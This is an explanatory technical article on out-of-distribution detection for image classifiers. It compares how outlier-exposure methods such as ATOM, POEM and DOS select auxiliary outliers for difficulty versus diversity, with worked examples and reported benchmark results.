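# Diversity-driven selection and augmentation of auxiliary outliers for novelty detection

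## How training on outliers works and why their coverage matters

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses has no correct label for a photograph of a tractor. An ordinary classifier would return a wrong label without warning, whereas a system that detects OOD inputs can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. In-distribution (ID) data are inputs from the classes and source used to train the classifier, and OOD data, or novel inputs, are test inputs from outside those classes.

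One effective way to build a novelty detector is to train a classifier with auxiliary outliers and penalise it for confident answers on them. Auxiliary outliers are inputs from outside the known classes that stand in for the novel inputs the classifier will meet later. Developers take them from a larger collection, the outlier pool, which may hold hundreds of thousands of images or more. Nobody knows in advance which novel inputs will appear in use, and researchers disagree about which outliers prepare a classifier best.

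### Why a classifier answers when it should abstain

A neural classifier with K classes computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential turns modest gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities, so logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 94%. The probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so a classifier of cats, dogs and horses must divide all the probability among those three even when the image shows a tractor. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

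Part of the explanation is geometric. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks of ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and the logits are linear functions of the input within each one. A straight path away from the origin eventually enters an unbounded region and stays there. In almost every direction, the gap between the largest logit and the others then grows in proportion to distance, and the top probability approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a fixed range, but it does show that nothing in the architecture lowers confidence as inputs become less like the training data.

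Confidence still carries some information. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the top probability tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on correctly classified ID inputs, even where both are high, and they turned this into the field's standard baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

S(x) = the largest of p_1(x), …, p_K(x)

The detector accepts x as ID if S(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. Practitioners usually set the threshold τ so that 95% of ID inputs pass. The decision boundary between ID and OOD is the surface where S(x) = τ.

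### The outlier exposure objective and its variants

With MSP alone, the boundary falls wherever ordinary training happens to leave it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed to shape it directly. Outlier exposure (OE) adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

loss = average over ID images of −log p_y(x) + λ × average over outliers of H(U, p(x′))

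Here p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class, U is the uniform distribution over the K classes, and H(U, p) = −(1/K) Σ log p_k is the cross-entropy between U and p, which is smallest when all K probabilities are equal. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count. For images, Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 and fine-tuned a trained network for ten epochs.

If the network gives the tractor, a training outlier, probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for horse, the outlier loss is −(ln 0.90 + ln 0.07 + ln 0.03)/3, or about 2.09. If further training changes these probabilities to 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, the loss falls to 1.11, close to its minimum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the MSP score falls from 0.90 to 0.40. With a threshold of 0.70, the detector would accept the tractor as a known class before this training and flag it as novel afterward.

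The slope of this loss with respect to each logit is p_k − 1/K, so in the same example the cat logit gets a downward push of 0.57 at first and 0.07 at the end. An outlier on which the network is already unsure therefore changes the network very little. This is one reason to consider an outlier's difficulty, meaning how strongly the current model mistakes it for ID data. *AOE* (2026) argues that the uniform target suppresses differences between class predictions too aggressively, and replaces it with a softened copy of the model's own prediction.

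A common variant adds a (K+1)-th class, "none of these", and trains the network to assign outliers to it with the absent-category loss, −log p(K+1 | x′). The detector then uses 1 − p(K+1 | x) as its ID score. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) and *DOS* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) both train this way, although Hendrycks and colleagues had found that classifiers with a reject class detected novelty less well than ordinary ones trained with OE. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, reports that the extra class disrupts the features of a network that has already been fine-tuned, so it used general-purpose pretrained weights for this variant.

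The energy loss drops probabilities altogether. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, score an input by its energy, computed from the logits f_k:

E(x) = −log Σ exp f_k(x)

Low energy indicates in-distribution (ID) data. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 10, so energy keeps information about the overall size of the logits that is lost in the softmax. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck) gave a CIFAR-10 image a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, different enough to distinguish the two images.

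For training, Liu and colleagues add a penalty with two margins:

(max(0, E(x) − m_in))² for each ID image, and (max(0, m_out − E(x′)))² for each outlier

On CIFAR-10, the best margins were −23 for ID images and −5 for outliers. If the house number had been a training outlier, its penalty would have been 2.11², or about 4.5, and would have shrunk to zero as its energy rose to −5. An example past its margin incurs no penalty, whereas OE penalizes an outlier until the model gives every class equal probability.

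### Scoring a detector on ten images

Suppose a detector gives ten test images the following scores, where a higher score means "more like ID".

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID images | 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.72 |
| Five OOD images | 0.95, 0.61, 0.55, 0.48, 0.35 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs; lower is better. With only five ID images, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.72. One of the five OOD images scores above it, at 0.95, so FPR95 is 20%. TNR95 is the share of OOD inputs correctly rejected at the same threshold, so it always equals 100% minus FPR95, here 80%.

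AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The table contains 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD image, and the ID image scores higher in 22 of them, so AUROC is 88%. FPR95 and AUROC can respond quite differently to the same change. If the lowest-scoring ID image had scored 0.50 instead of 0.72, FPR95 would have tripled to 60%, while AUROC would have fallen to 80%.

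Papers differ on whether OOD or ID inputs count as the positives in FPR95. Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the ten images that would be 60%, because catching the OOD image with a score of 0.95 means also flagging three ID images. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

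Using their own definition of FPR95, Hendrycks and colleagues cut the average from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In 2020, Liu and colleagues, who use the definition given first, compared OE and energy training with the same outliers and training settings. FPR95 fell from 8.5% with OE to 3.3% with the energy loss on CIFAR-10, and from 58.1% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100, with almost no loss of classification accuracy. Accuracy fell more when Jiang and colleagues trained a different network on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs with a smaller outlier pool: it was 75.6% without outliers, 74.4% with OE and 68.7% with the energy loss.

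### The usual pools and test sets

The early CIFAR experiments drew their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection that its owners later withdrew because of offensive content. Its usual replacements are TI-300K, a subset of 300,000 of its images, and ImageNet-RC, a shrunken version of the ImageNet photograph collection. The six standard OOD test sets for CIFAR are SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes), iSUN (scenes), and the cropped and resized versions of LSUN (scenes).

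The six customary test sets are all rather easy in the sense that an average over them measures far novelty. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) made this distinction explicit. Near novelty differs from the ID data only in what the images depict, while far novelty also differs in style or domain. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) as near, and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's thousand classes leave no obvious way to define "near" by meaning, so for ImageNet *OpenOOD v1.5* sorts the test sets by how badly existing detectors do on them. "Near" there partly means difficult for those detectors.

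OpenOOD v1.5 also requires that training outliers and test images share no categories. The benchmark's first version broke this rule, which, according to the paper, turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. The new version supplies separate outlier pools, TIN-597 for CIFAR and ImageNet-800 for a 200-class version of ImageNet.

The choice of outlier pool can matter more than the choice of method. With plain OE on CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 47.1% using TI-300K and 10.0% using ImageNet-RC. They attributed the weaker results with TI-300K to its small size. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding of Hendrycks and colleagues that 50,000 of the Tiny Images worked nearly as well as the full collection, though they only fine-tuned briefly. Part of the gap may instead arise because a network trained on shrunken photographs learns to detect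 traces of the shrinking. On resized LSUN and on iSUN, the error fell from over 45% to 0.0%. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) raises the broader concern that detectors overfit to differences between datasets when the outliers and ID images come from different ones.

For data other than photographs, a large pool of outliers may not exist. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber et al., 2026) gives the example of detecting faulty machines by their sound. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but defects are rare, and varied recordings of them are even rarer.

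### What the training outliers leave uncovered

Even the largest pool contains only a sample of the possible outliers. The OE loss averages over the outliers in the training set and does not directly constrain the network elsewhere. If the outliers for the cat, dog and horse classifier are all vehicles and furniture, the boundary can become tight on that side but stay loose where zebras and foxes would fall. Jiang and colleagues call such a boundary locally rather than globally compact. In *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) express the mismatch between training outliers and real OOD data as a distance between their distributions.

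How bad this is in practice depends on the novelty. OE can help detect novelties very different from its training outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers, the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of novelties (FPR95) fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on icons and emojis. But OE helped little when the novelty resembled the classifier's own classes. With CIFAR-10 images as novelty for a CIFAR-100 classifier, FPR95 only fell from 64.9% to 62.1% and AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7%. For a scene classifier tested on scene categories it had never seen, FPR95 did not improve (87.3% before, 87.5% after). These classifiers drew their outliers from pools of millions of images, so a large pool is evidently not enough in such cases.

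More varied outliers seem to help, up to a point. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and got an average AUPR, a precision-based relative of AUROC, of 78.5%. It rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and further classes added almost nothing. Adding classes also adds images unless the total is fixed, so the comparison does not isolate variety, but together with the result for 50,000 Tiny Images it suggests that variety helps. When they gave difficult outliers more weight, detection of the hardest anomalies improved, but detection of plain noise got slightly worse.

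Some researchers avoid using an outlier pool because the results depend on it. *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns of bias towards the kinds of OOD data seen in training and works with an already trained network instead, and *BootOOD* (2025) builds artificial outliers from the ID features alone. New methods still build on outlier exposure, including the one in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, November 2026).

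Researchers who keep the pool disagree about how to use it. ATOM (Chen and colleagues) and POEM (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) select the most difficult outliers, because random draws consist largely of easy ones that barely move the boundary. Jiang and colleagues argue that difficult outliers cluster in a few regions, so their method, DOS, selects outliers from across the pool. Others think no selection from a fixed pool gives enough coverage, so they make new outliers by transforming existing ones.

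## The case for choosing the most difficult outliers

Difficult outliers give the network a stronger training signal than outliers drawn at random. With the absent-category loss, each outlier pushes up the logit of the reject class ("none of these") with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network already gives that class. An easy outlier with p = 0.99 therefore pushes with a strength of 0.01, and a difficult one with p = 0.20 pushes with a strength of 0.80. In a random batch of 95 easy outliers and 5 difficult ones, the average strength is about 0.05. In a batch of only difficult outliers, it is 0.80, sixteen times as much for the same amount of computing.

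Easy outliers seem to dominate in practice. Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random draws from 80 Million Tiny Images and, at epoch 30, scored 400,000 candidates from the pool. Most had a reject probability close to 1, and the scores became more concentrated there as training went on.

On this view, training should focus on the outliers that the model still mistakes for ID data. For a classifier of cats, dogs and horses, a zebra helps locate the edge of the horse class, while a tractor adds nothing to training once the network rejects it. A boundary tight enough to exclude the zebra should also exclude outliers farther from the ID data. The idea is older than OOD detection. Chen and colleagues trace it to face detectors of the 1990s, whose developers kept adding background patches that the detector had mistaken for faces. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and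 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes another early method, which resamples the outlier pool so that images on the boundary have more influence on training.

### How ATOM and NTOM select outliers

Before each epoch, ATOM (adversarial training with informative outlier mining) draws N candidates at random from the pool and computes the current network's reject probability for each. It sorts them from lowest to highest probability, which puts the most difficult first, then skips the first qN and trains on the next n. For CIFAR, N was 400,000 and n was 100,000, so q = 0 selects the most difficult quarter of the candidates and q = 0.75 selects the easiest.

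ATOM also perturbs the pixels of half of the outliers in each batch very slightly, in whatever way makes the network most likely to accept them. NTOM ("natural training") skips this step but keeps the selection.

The quantile parameter q exists because the most difficult candidates may not be outliers at all. The CIFAR datasets are labelled subsets of Tiny Images, and removing exact copies still leaves near-duplicates in the pool. A photograph of a horse that slips in as an "outlier" will have a very low reject probability and go straight to the top of the list, and training on it teaches the network to reject horses. The effect of q on ATOM's FPR95, averaged over six ordinary test sets, was large:

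| q | SVHN as ID | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most difficult quarter) | 0.07% | 2.24% | 44.38% |
| 0.125 | 1.30% | 1.69% | 26.91% |
| 0.25 | 1.36% | 2.34% | 32.43% |
| 0.5 | 2.11% | 4.03% | 32.30% |
| 0.75 (easiest quarter) | 2.91% | 5.35% | 38.56% |

With Tiny Images as the outlier pool, the most difficult outliers (q = 0) worked best for house numbers, which hardly overlap with the images in that pool. For CIFAR-100 they were the worst of the five settings of q, and Chen and colleagues' validation procedure chose q = 0.5, which means training on outliers easier than the median candidate. When they switched the pool to ImageNet-RC, which has far fewer near-duplicates, q = 0 was best for all three datasets. So the advice to pick the most difficult outliers holds only when the pool has few near-duplicates of the training data.

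### What the selection gained

The main experiment trained DenseNet, a standard image network, for 100 epochs with Tiny Images as the pool. ATOM reached an FPR95 of 1.69% on CIFAR-10 and 32.30% on CIFAR-100, against 3.66% and 49.21% for OE. ATOM and OE differ in their losses as well as their outliers, so a better test of the selection is to compare ATOM with its own training procedure using randomly drawn outliers, which gave 2.65% and 51.50%. Selection produced a large gain on CIFAR-100, but difficulty cannot fully explain it, because even the easiest quarter (38.56%) did much better than random draws. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

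The pool also affected the size of the advantage. With ImageNet-RC, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 15.49% for ATOM and 18.52% for OE.

ATOM's most striking results concern deliberate attacks. When an attacker who knew the network could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, OE's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.66% to 99.94%. Under the same attack, FPR95 was 20.55% for ATOM and 44.31% for adversarial training with random outliers. NTOM's FPR95 was 1.87% on unaltered images, nearly as good as ATOM's, but 99.90% under attack. Selecting difficult outliers therefore made adversarial training more effective but gave almost no protection without it.

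### How POEM explores the pool

A greedy rule such as NTOM's relies on the current model's scores. If the model has seen few images of some kind, it may place them far from the boundary based on little evidence, and the rule will then keep leaving them out. Jiang and colleagues later found that greedy selection does favour some kinds of image over others.

*POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) treats selection as exploration. It uses Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The method keeps a probability distribution over the possible payoffs, draws one possibility from it at random, acts as if that possibility were true, and then updates the distribution. It often chooses options that look good, and it occasionally chooses uncertain ones because some draws make them look good.

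In POEM the payoff is closeness to the boundary. A linear function of the network's last-layer features φ(x) gives each image an outlier logit f(x) = wᵀφ(x), which is zero where the image is equally likely to be ID or an outlier. The boundary score is −|f(x)|, so it is highest at the boundary. To estimate w, POEM uses Bayesian linear regression with a target logit of 3 for outliers and −3 for ID images, which correspond to outlier probabilities of about 95% and 5%. The distribution over w after seeing the data, called the posterior, has a closed form:

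w ~ Normal(σ⁻² A⁻¹ Φ y, A⁻¹), where A = σ⁻² ΦΦᵀ + Σ⁻¹

Φ contains the features of recent training images, y contains their target logits, Σ is the prior covariance, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the targets. A is large in feature directions that many images share, so w varies little between draws in those directions and much more in directions with few images.

Suppose zebras have an average logit of 0.2 with almost no uncertainty, and toy horses, which the network has rarely seen, have an average of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A greedy rule would always select the zebras. With Thompson sampling, a toy horse is closer to the boundary than a zebra in about 6% of draws. POEM uses a single draw of w for a whole epoch, so when a draw places toy horses closer to the boundary, many of them are likely to enter training together.

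Each epoch then has four steps:

1. Draw one w from the posterior.
2. Score a pool of 400,000 candidates and keep the 50,000 with the highest boundary scores.
3. Train the network for one epoch on these and the ID images, using the energy loss.
4. Update the posterior with features from the last four epochs.

POEM also selects different outliers from ATOM. With q = 0, ATOM selects the images that the network most confidently misclassifies as ID data. POEM would skip these images because their logits in POEM would be strongly negative rather than close to zero. This may give POEM some of the protection against near-duplicates that ATOM gets from q, without a parameter to tune.

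### POEM's results

Ming and colleagues trained a DenseNet for 100 epochs with ImageNet-RC as the pool and tested it on the six customary datasets. These are their average FPR95 scores from 2022:

| Method | How it chose outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | At random | 9.66% | 19.54% |
| Energy loss | At random | 4.62% | 19.25% |
| NTOM | Most difficult | 4.38% | 19.96% |
| POEM | Thompson sampling | 2.54% | 15.14% |

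POEM and the energy-loss baseline use the same loss, so the difference between their scores is good evidence that POEM's way of selecting outliers helps. The difference is also larger than the run-to-run variation, which for POEM on CIFAR-100 was a standard deviation of 1.16 points over five runs. Surprisingly, NTOM's greedy selection did no better than random selection on CIFAR-100.

Part of POEM's lead over NTOM comes from its energy loss. When Ming and colleagues trained POEM with NTOM's reject-class loss instead, its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 17.11%. So about 2.85 of the 4.82 points between the two methods come from outlier selection and 1.97 from the loss.

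Tripling the number of random outliers per epoch barely changed the energy-loss baseline, from 19.25% to 19.19%, but raised its training time from 5.0 to 8.9 hours, compared with 10.3 hours for POEM. This is perhaps the best single piece of evidence that most random outliers are wasted, at least with this pool.

Two other results suggest that coverage still matters. Halving the pool raised POEM's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by two thirds, from 2.54% to 4.23%, although AUROC barely changed and Ming and colleagues describe the method as insensitive to pool size. A CIFAR-100 model they released made no errors on two of the six test sets but wrongly accepted 49.85% of the images in another, so a boundary that is tight in some places can evidently be very loose elsewhere.

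### The argument from two Gaussians

Ming and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about a simplified setting. The features of ID data follow a spherical Gaussian distribution with centre μ and variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Auxiliary outliers follow the same distribution, but centred at −μ. The classifier is linear, with a boundary through the origin. Its direction θ̂ is calculated by subtracting the sum of n outliers from the sum of n ID examples and dividing the result by 2n.

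Both kinds of error, rejecting ID data and accepting outliers, then equal the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds μᵀθ̂/(σ‖θ̂‖). A larger value of this quantity means fewer errors. If the selected outliers have an average |f(x)| of at most ε, the theorem guarantees with high probability that

μᵀθ̂/(σ‖θ̂‖) ≥ (‖μ‖² − σ^(1/2)‖μ‖^(3/2) − σ²ε/2) / (2√(σ²(d + 1/σ)/n + ‖μ‖²))

Choosing outliers closer to the boundary makes ε smaller. The right-hand side then rises, and the largest error that the theorem allows falls.

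The analysis makes strong assumptions about the shape of the data. All the outliers lie in one round cloud on one side of the ID data, and the OOD test inputs come from the same cloud, so there is no second cluster for the selection to miss. Ming and colleagues also sketch a looser version in which the test cloud may shift by up to a quarter of ‖μ‖ in any direction. They have no simple formula for the boundary score in that case and say only that they expect a similar result.

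A more basic problem is that the theorem bounds the error without comparing selected outliers with random ones. In this model, random outliers are better. Their mean is −μ, so subtracting them strengthens the correct direction. Outliers on the boundary average zero along that direction, so subtracting them adds only noise. With σ = 1, ‖μ‖ = 3, 100 dimensions and 100 examples of each kind, the typical error is about 0.18% with random outliers and 0.33% with outliers exactly on the boundary. A neural network does not learn by averaging, so this is not evidence against POEM, but it does mean that the case for POEM rests on the experiments.

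The theory behind ATOM gives a clearer reason to choose difficult outliers. Chen and colleagues model the detector as a ball that should enclose the ID data, and the difficulty is finding its centre. Outliers just beyond the ID data help locate it because a badly placed ball will contain some of them, whereas distant outliers fall outside every plausible ball. The method therefore estimates the centre from the ID data, keeps only the outliers within a certain range of distances from that estimate, and shifts the centre until as few of these as possible fall inside the ball. If γ measures the gap between ID and OOD data, the number of ID examples needed falls from roughly d/γ² to d/γ⁴.

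This proof requires the nearby outliers to surround the ID data. A parameter η measures how well they cover the sparsest direction, from 1 for perfectly even coverage down to 0 for a gap. The number of outliers needed for the guarantee grows as 1/η² and exponentially with γ⁴. With perfectly even coverage the exponential term disappears, and with a gap in any direction there is no guarantee. Even in the theory written to support mining, then, difficult outliers are enough only if they are also well spread.

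### Sorting outliers into kinds on long-tailed data

More recent work still mines outliers but takes into account which classes they resemble. In long-tailed data, a few "head" classes have many training images and the "tail" classes have few. In the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, for instance, the largest class has 5,000 images and the smallest has 50. Detectors trained on such data tend to mistake tail-class images for novel ones and novel images for members of head classes. According to *MARVEL* (2026), a method for medical images, recent work in this area commonly uses auxiliary outliers with adapted forms of OE.

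Earlier long-tailed methods mostly drew auxiliary outliers at random. In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025) instead draw three times as many as they need at each training step and score each one by the total probability the network assigns to the tail classes. They sort the outliers by score and split them into equal thirds, called tail-like, neutral and head-like. For the first three quarters of training, each batch takes equal numbers from the three groups. In the last quarter, it takes only neutral outliers, which they regard as the most ambiguous and challenging.

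On the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, adding this selection to their class-specific losses raised AUROC from 74.15% to 75.29% and classification accuracy from 40.11% to 41.70%. FPR95, with OOD inputs as the positives, fell from 65.81% to 63.33%. These gains are modest, but only the choice of outliers changed in the comparison.

It is less clear what the method selects for. The score leaves out the reject class, so an outlier that the network already rejects with near certainty can still count as neutral. Taking equal numbers from three equal thirds of a random draw also gives, on average, the same mix as the draw itself. The method therefore differs meaningfully from random selection only in the final quarter of training. When Feng and colleagues varied the schedule, they found that extra epochs with mixed outliers helped more than extra epochs with neutral ones.

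## The case for choosing a varied subset: diverse outlier sampling

Ranking outliers by difficulty alone can fill the top of the list with similar images. To check whether this happens, Jiang and colleagues sorted the TI-300K images into six groups with K-means. This algorithm places k centres among a set of points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Here, the points were image features from a separate network pretrained on downsized ImageNet photographs. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, ATOM-style greedy selection took nearly twice as many outliers from one group as from another.

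That ratio is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compare the greedy selection only with an exactly even split, but k-means groups are rarely equal in size, so a random draw would be uneven too. Part of the imbalance may therefore come from the pool.

They then trained one DenseNet on outliers from a single group and another on the same number of outliers taken evenly from all six. FPR95 was much lower with six groups, and the network trained on one group gave many more OOD images scores close to those of ID images. Training on a very narrow set of outliers therefore makes detection much worse, which is a reason to worry about greedy selection. But greedy selection drew on all six groups, so its set was much less narrow, and the test doesn't show that its bias is large enough to matter.

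In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) varied the number of categories and the number of images separately, which the earlier experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues did not do. The ID data was again CIFAR-100. When they fixed the number of outliers at a tenth of ImageNet-RC but drew them from fewer categories, every method they tested did markedly worse. When they kept all 1,000 categories but used fewer images, the results stayed fairly stable.

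*RODEO* (2025) gives a small theoretical example of how training on a narrow set of outliers can fail. The OOD inputs form a tight cluster at a fixed distance α, but in an unknown direction. A classifier trained on outliers in direction a′ learns to reject inputs on that side. If the OOD inputs lie on the opposite side, at −αa′/‖a′‖, the classifier accepts them all and its error rises to 50%, no better than guessing. Training on outliers in many directions would prevent this failure. Ming and colleagues' main theorem for POEM assumes this case does not occur. *RODEO* also argues that outliers should lie near the ID data, so its example supports choosing outliers that are both varied and difficult, as DOS does.

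### How DOS selects outliers

DOS, short for diverse outlier sampling, still prefers difficult outliers but compares each one only with similar images. At the start of an epoch, it draws a set of candidates at random from the pool and splits them into groups, one for each training step. Each step then goes as follows, for a batch of 64 ID images:

1. Score every candidate x with the current network by 1 − p(K+1 | x), where p(K+1 | x) is the probability of the reject class. A high score means a difficult outlier.
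2. Take each candidate's feature vector z from the network's second-to-last layer and divide it by its length, giving z/‖z‖.
3. Sort these vectors into 64 clusters with K-means, one for each ID image in the batch.
4. Pick the candidate with the highest score from each cluster.
5. Update the network on the 64 ID images and the 64 selected outliers.

In step 3, K-means looks for the clusters C_i, with centres μ_i, that minimise

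Σ_i Σ_{x in C_i} ‖ z/‖z‖ − μ_i ‖²

The loss in step 5 is the usual classification loss plus the absent-category loss, with equal weight.

The procedure needs no labels for the outliers and no second network. It also adds no parameter to tune, because the number of clusters follows from the batch size.

DOS's preference for difficult outliers is fairly mild. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch takes 782 steps. If the candidates include all of TI-300K, each step has about 384 of them, and DOS picks the most difficult image from each cluster, which has six similar images on average. If a cluster has only one image, DOS picks it however easy it is.

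DOS also computes new clusters at every step. It therefore ensures variety within each batch but not over a whole epoch, and two consecutive batches may contain very similar outliers. Jiang and colleagues chose this scheme because clustering the full pool at once would take too long.

### Why the features must have equal length

K-means groups points by straight-line distance, which depends on the lengths of the feature vectors as well as their directions. Suppose two tractor photographs have features that point in the same direction, with lengths 4 and 10. They are 6 units apart. A sofa and a waterfall whose features are at right angles, each with length 2, are only 2.8 units apart, so k-means is more likely to group them together than to group the two tractors. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the tractors are 0 units apart and the sofa and waterfall are 1.4 units apart. In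 general, the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so it depends only on that angle.

The length of a feature vector tends to increase with the network's confidence, and OOD images usually produce shorter vectors than ID images do. Clustering the raw features would therefore group outliers partly by how much they resemble ID data, and the images that the network classifies most confidently would influence the clusters most. DOS already measures difficulty in a separate step, and the clusters are meant to distinguish kinds of images.

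In Jiang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 with TI-300K, normalised features (divided by their length) worked better than raw features or softmax probabilities. Transforming the raw features with PCA, which keeps only the main directions of variation, or whitening, which equalises the variation across directions, also helped, but less than normalisation did. Shen and colleagues also normalise features in their method, which compares how well two sets of directions reconstruct an image's features. This keeps scale from affecting the measurements.

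*Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues, 2024) argues against clustering on pixels, which have too many dimensions and too much irrelevant detail, or on logits, which keep little beyond what the network needs to name a class. Softmax probabilities have a similar problem. Once the network rejects both tractors and sofas with near certainty, their probability vectors are almost identical, so K-means can no longer separate them.

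### Diversity in a small example

Jiang and colleagues define the diversity of a set S of n selected outliers as the average distance from each one to its nearest neighbour in the set:

δ(S) = (1/n) Σ_i min_{j≠i} d(x_i, x_j)

They call the set diverse if δ(S) ≥ C, where the constant C is the minimum spread required. They do not specify C or the distance function d.

Suppose six candidates have features in a plane, so that a single angle describes each direction, and the budget allows three of them.

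| Direction | 10° | 12° | 100° | 105° | 200° | 205° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Greedy selection takes the outliers at 10°, 12° and 100°. Their distances to the nearest selected neighbour are 2, 2 and 88 degrees, so δ is about 30.7 degrees. K-means with three clusters pairs 10° with 12°, 100° with 105°, and 200° with 205°. DOS takes the harder outlier from each pair, at 10°, 100° and 200°. The nearest-neighbour distances are then 90, 90 and 100 degrees, so δ is about 93.3 degrees.

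The DOS choices are more spread out, but their total push on the network is weaker. Under the absent-category loss, an outlier's difficulty is also the strength of its push. The difficulties add up to 2.28 for the greedy choices and 1.70 for the DOS choices, a quarter less. However, DOS trains the network on the region around 200°, which greedy selection leaves out completely.

DOS picks the more difficult outlier from each pair, which makes the spread δ about three degrees smaller than the maximum. The maximum is 96.7 degrees, from the outliers at 10°, 105° and 205°, but their difficulties total only 1.50.

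*Streaming algorithms for robust max-min diversification* (2026), a paper about selecting widely separated points from large datasets, defines diversity more strictly, as the smallest distance between any two selected points. By that measure, the greedy set scores 2° and the DOS set 90°. The average is less strict because the one distant outlier, at 100°, accounts for nearly all of the greedy set's score.

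The argument for variety is about the outliers that the method did not select, but neither definition takes them into account. In the example, every unselected outlier is within 5 degrees of one that DOS chose, whereas under greedy selection the outlier at 205° is 105 degrees from the nearest chosen one. A set can also score well on δ by including a few isolated outliers while missing large parts of the pool.

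Jiang and colleagues evaluated real selections with another measure, the Calinski-Harabasz index, which divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them. DOS scored much higher on this index than greedy selection, and its outliers were about as difficult. DOS therefore seems to lose less difficulty in practice than in the small example, presumably because a real pool has difficult outliers in many regions.

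### DOS against random and greedy selection

The main comparison trains the same network with the same absent-category loss and changes only how it chooses outliers. The greedy method is NTOM, and ImageNet-10 is a set of ten ImageNet classes, with the other 990 as the outlier pool. These are the average FPR95 scores from the paper that Jiang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2024:

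| ID data and pool | DOS | Random | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, TI-300K | 24.4% | 39.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC | 3.2% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| ImageNet-10, other ImageNet classes | 20.7% | 28.5% | 52.6% |

Over three runs, the standard deviation for DOS was 1.36, 0.15 and 0.77 points in the three rows, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. With TI-300K, DOS also reached 75.5% classification accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost the same as a network trained without outliers.

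The results vary a lot between test sets. With TI-300K, two thirds of the average improvement over random selection comes from resized LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 38.1% to 8.2%, and iSUN, where it fell from 42.2% to 10.3%. Average FPR95 on the other four test sets fell from 39.7% to 31.9%. DOS did worse than random selection on Places365 scenes (59.6% against 54.9%). That weakness depends on the pool, because with ImageNet-RC DOS did much better than random selection on the same scenes (12.7% against 23.9%).

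On ImageNet-10, greedy selection had a worse FPR95 than ReAct (31.4%), a method that clips unusually large activations and uses no outliers. The failure looks less severe in AUROC, where greedy selection scored 94.6%, about two points below DOS at 96.8%.

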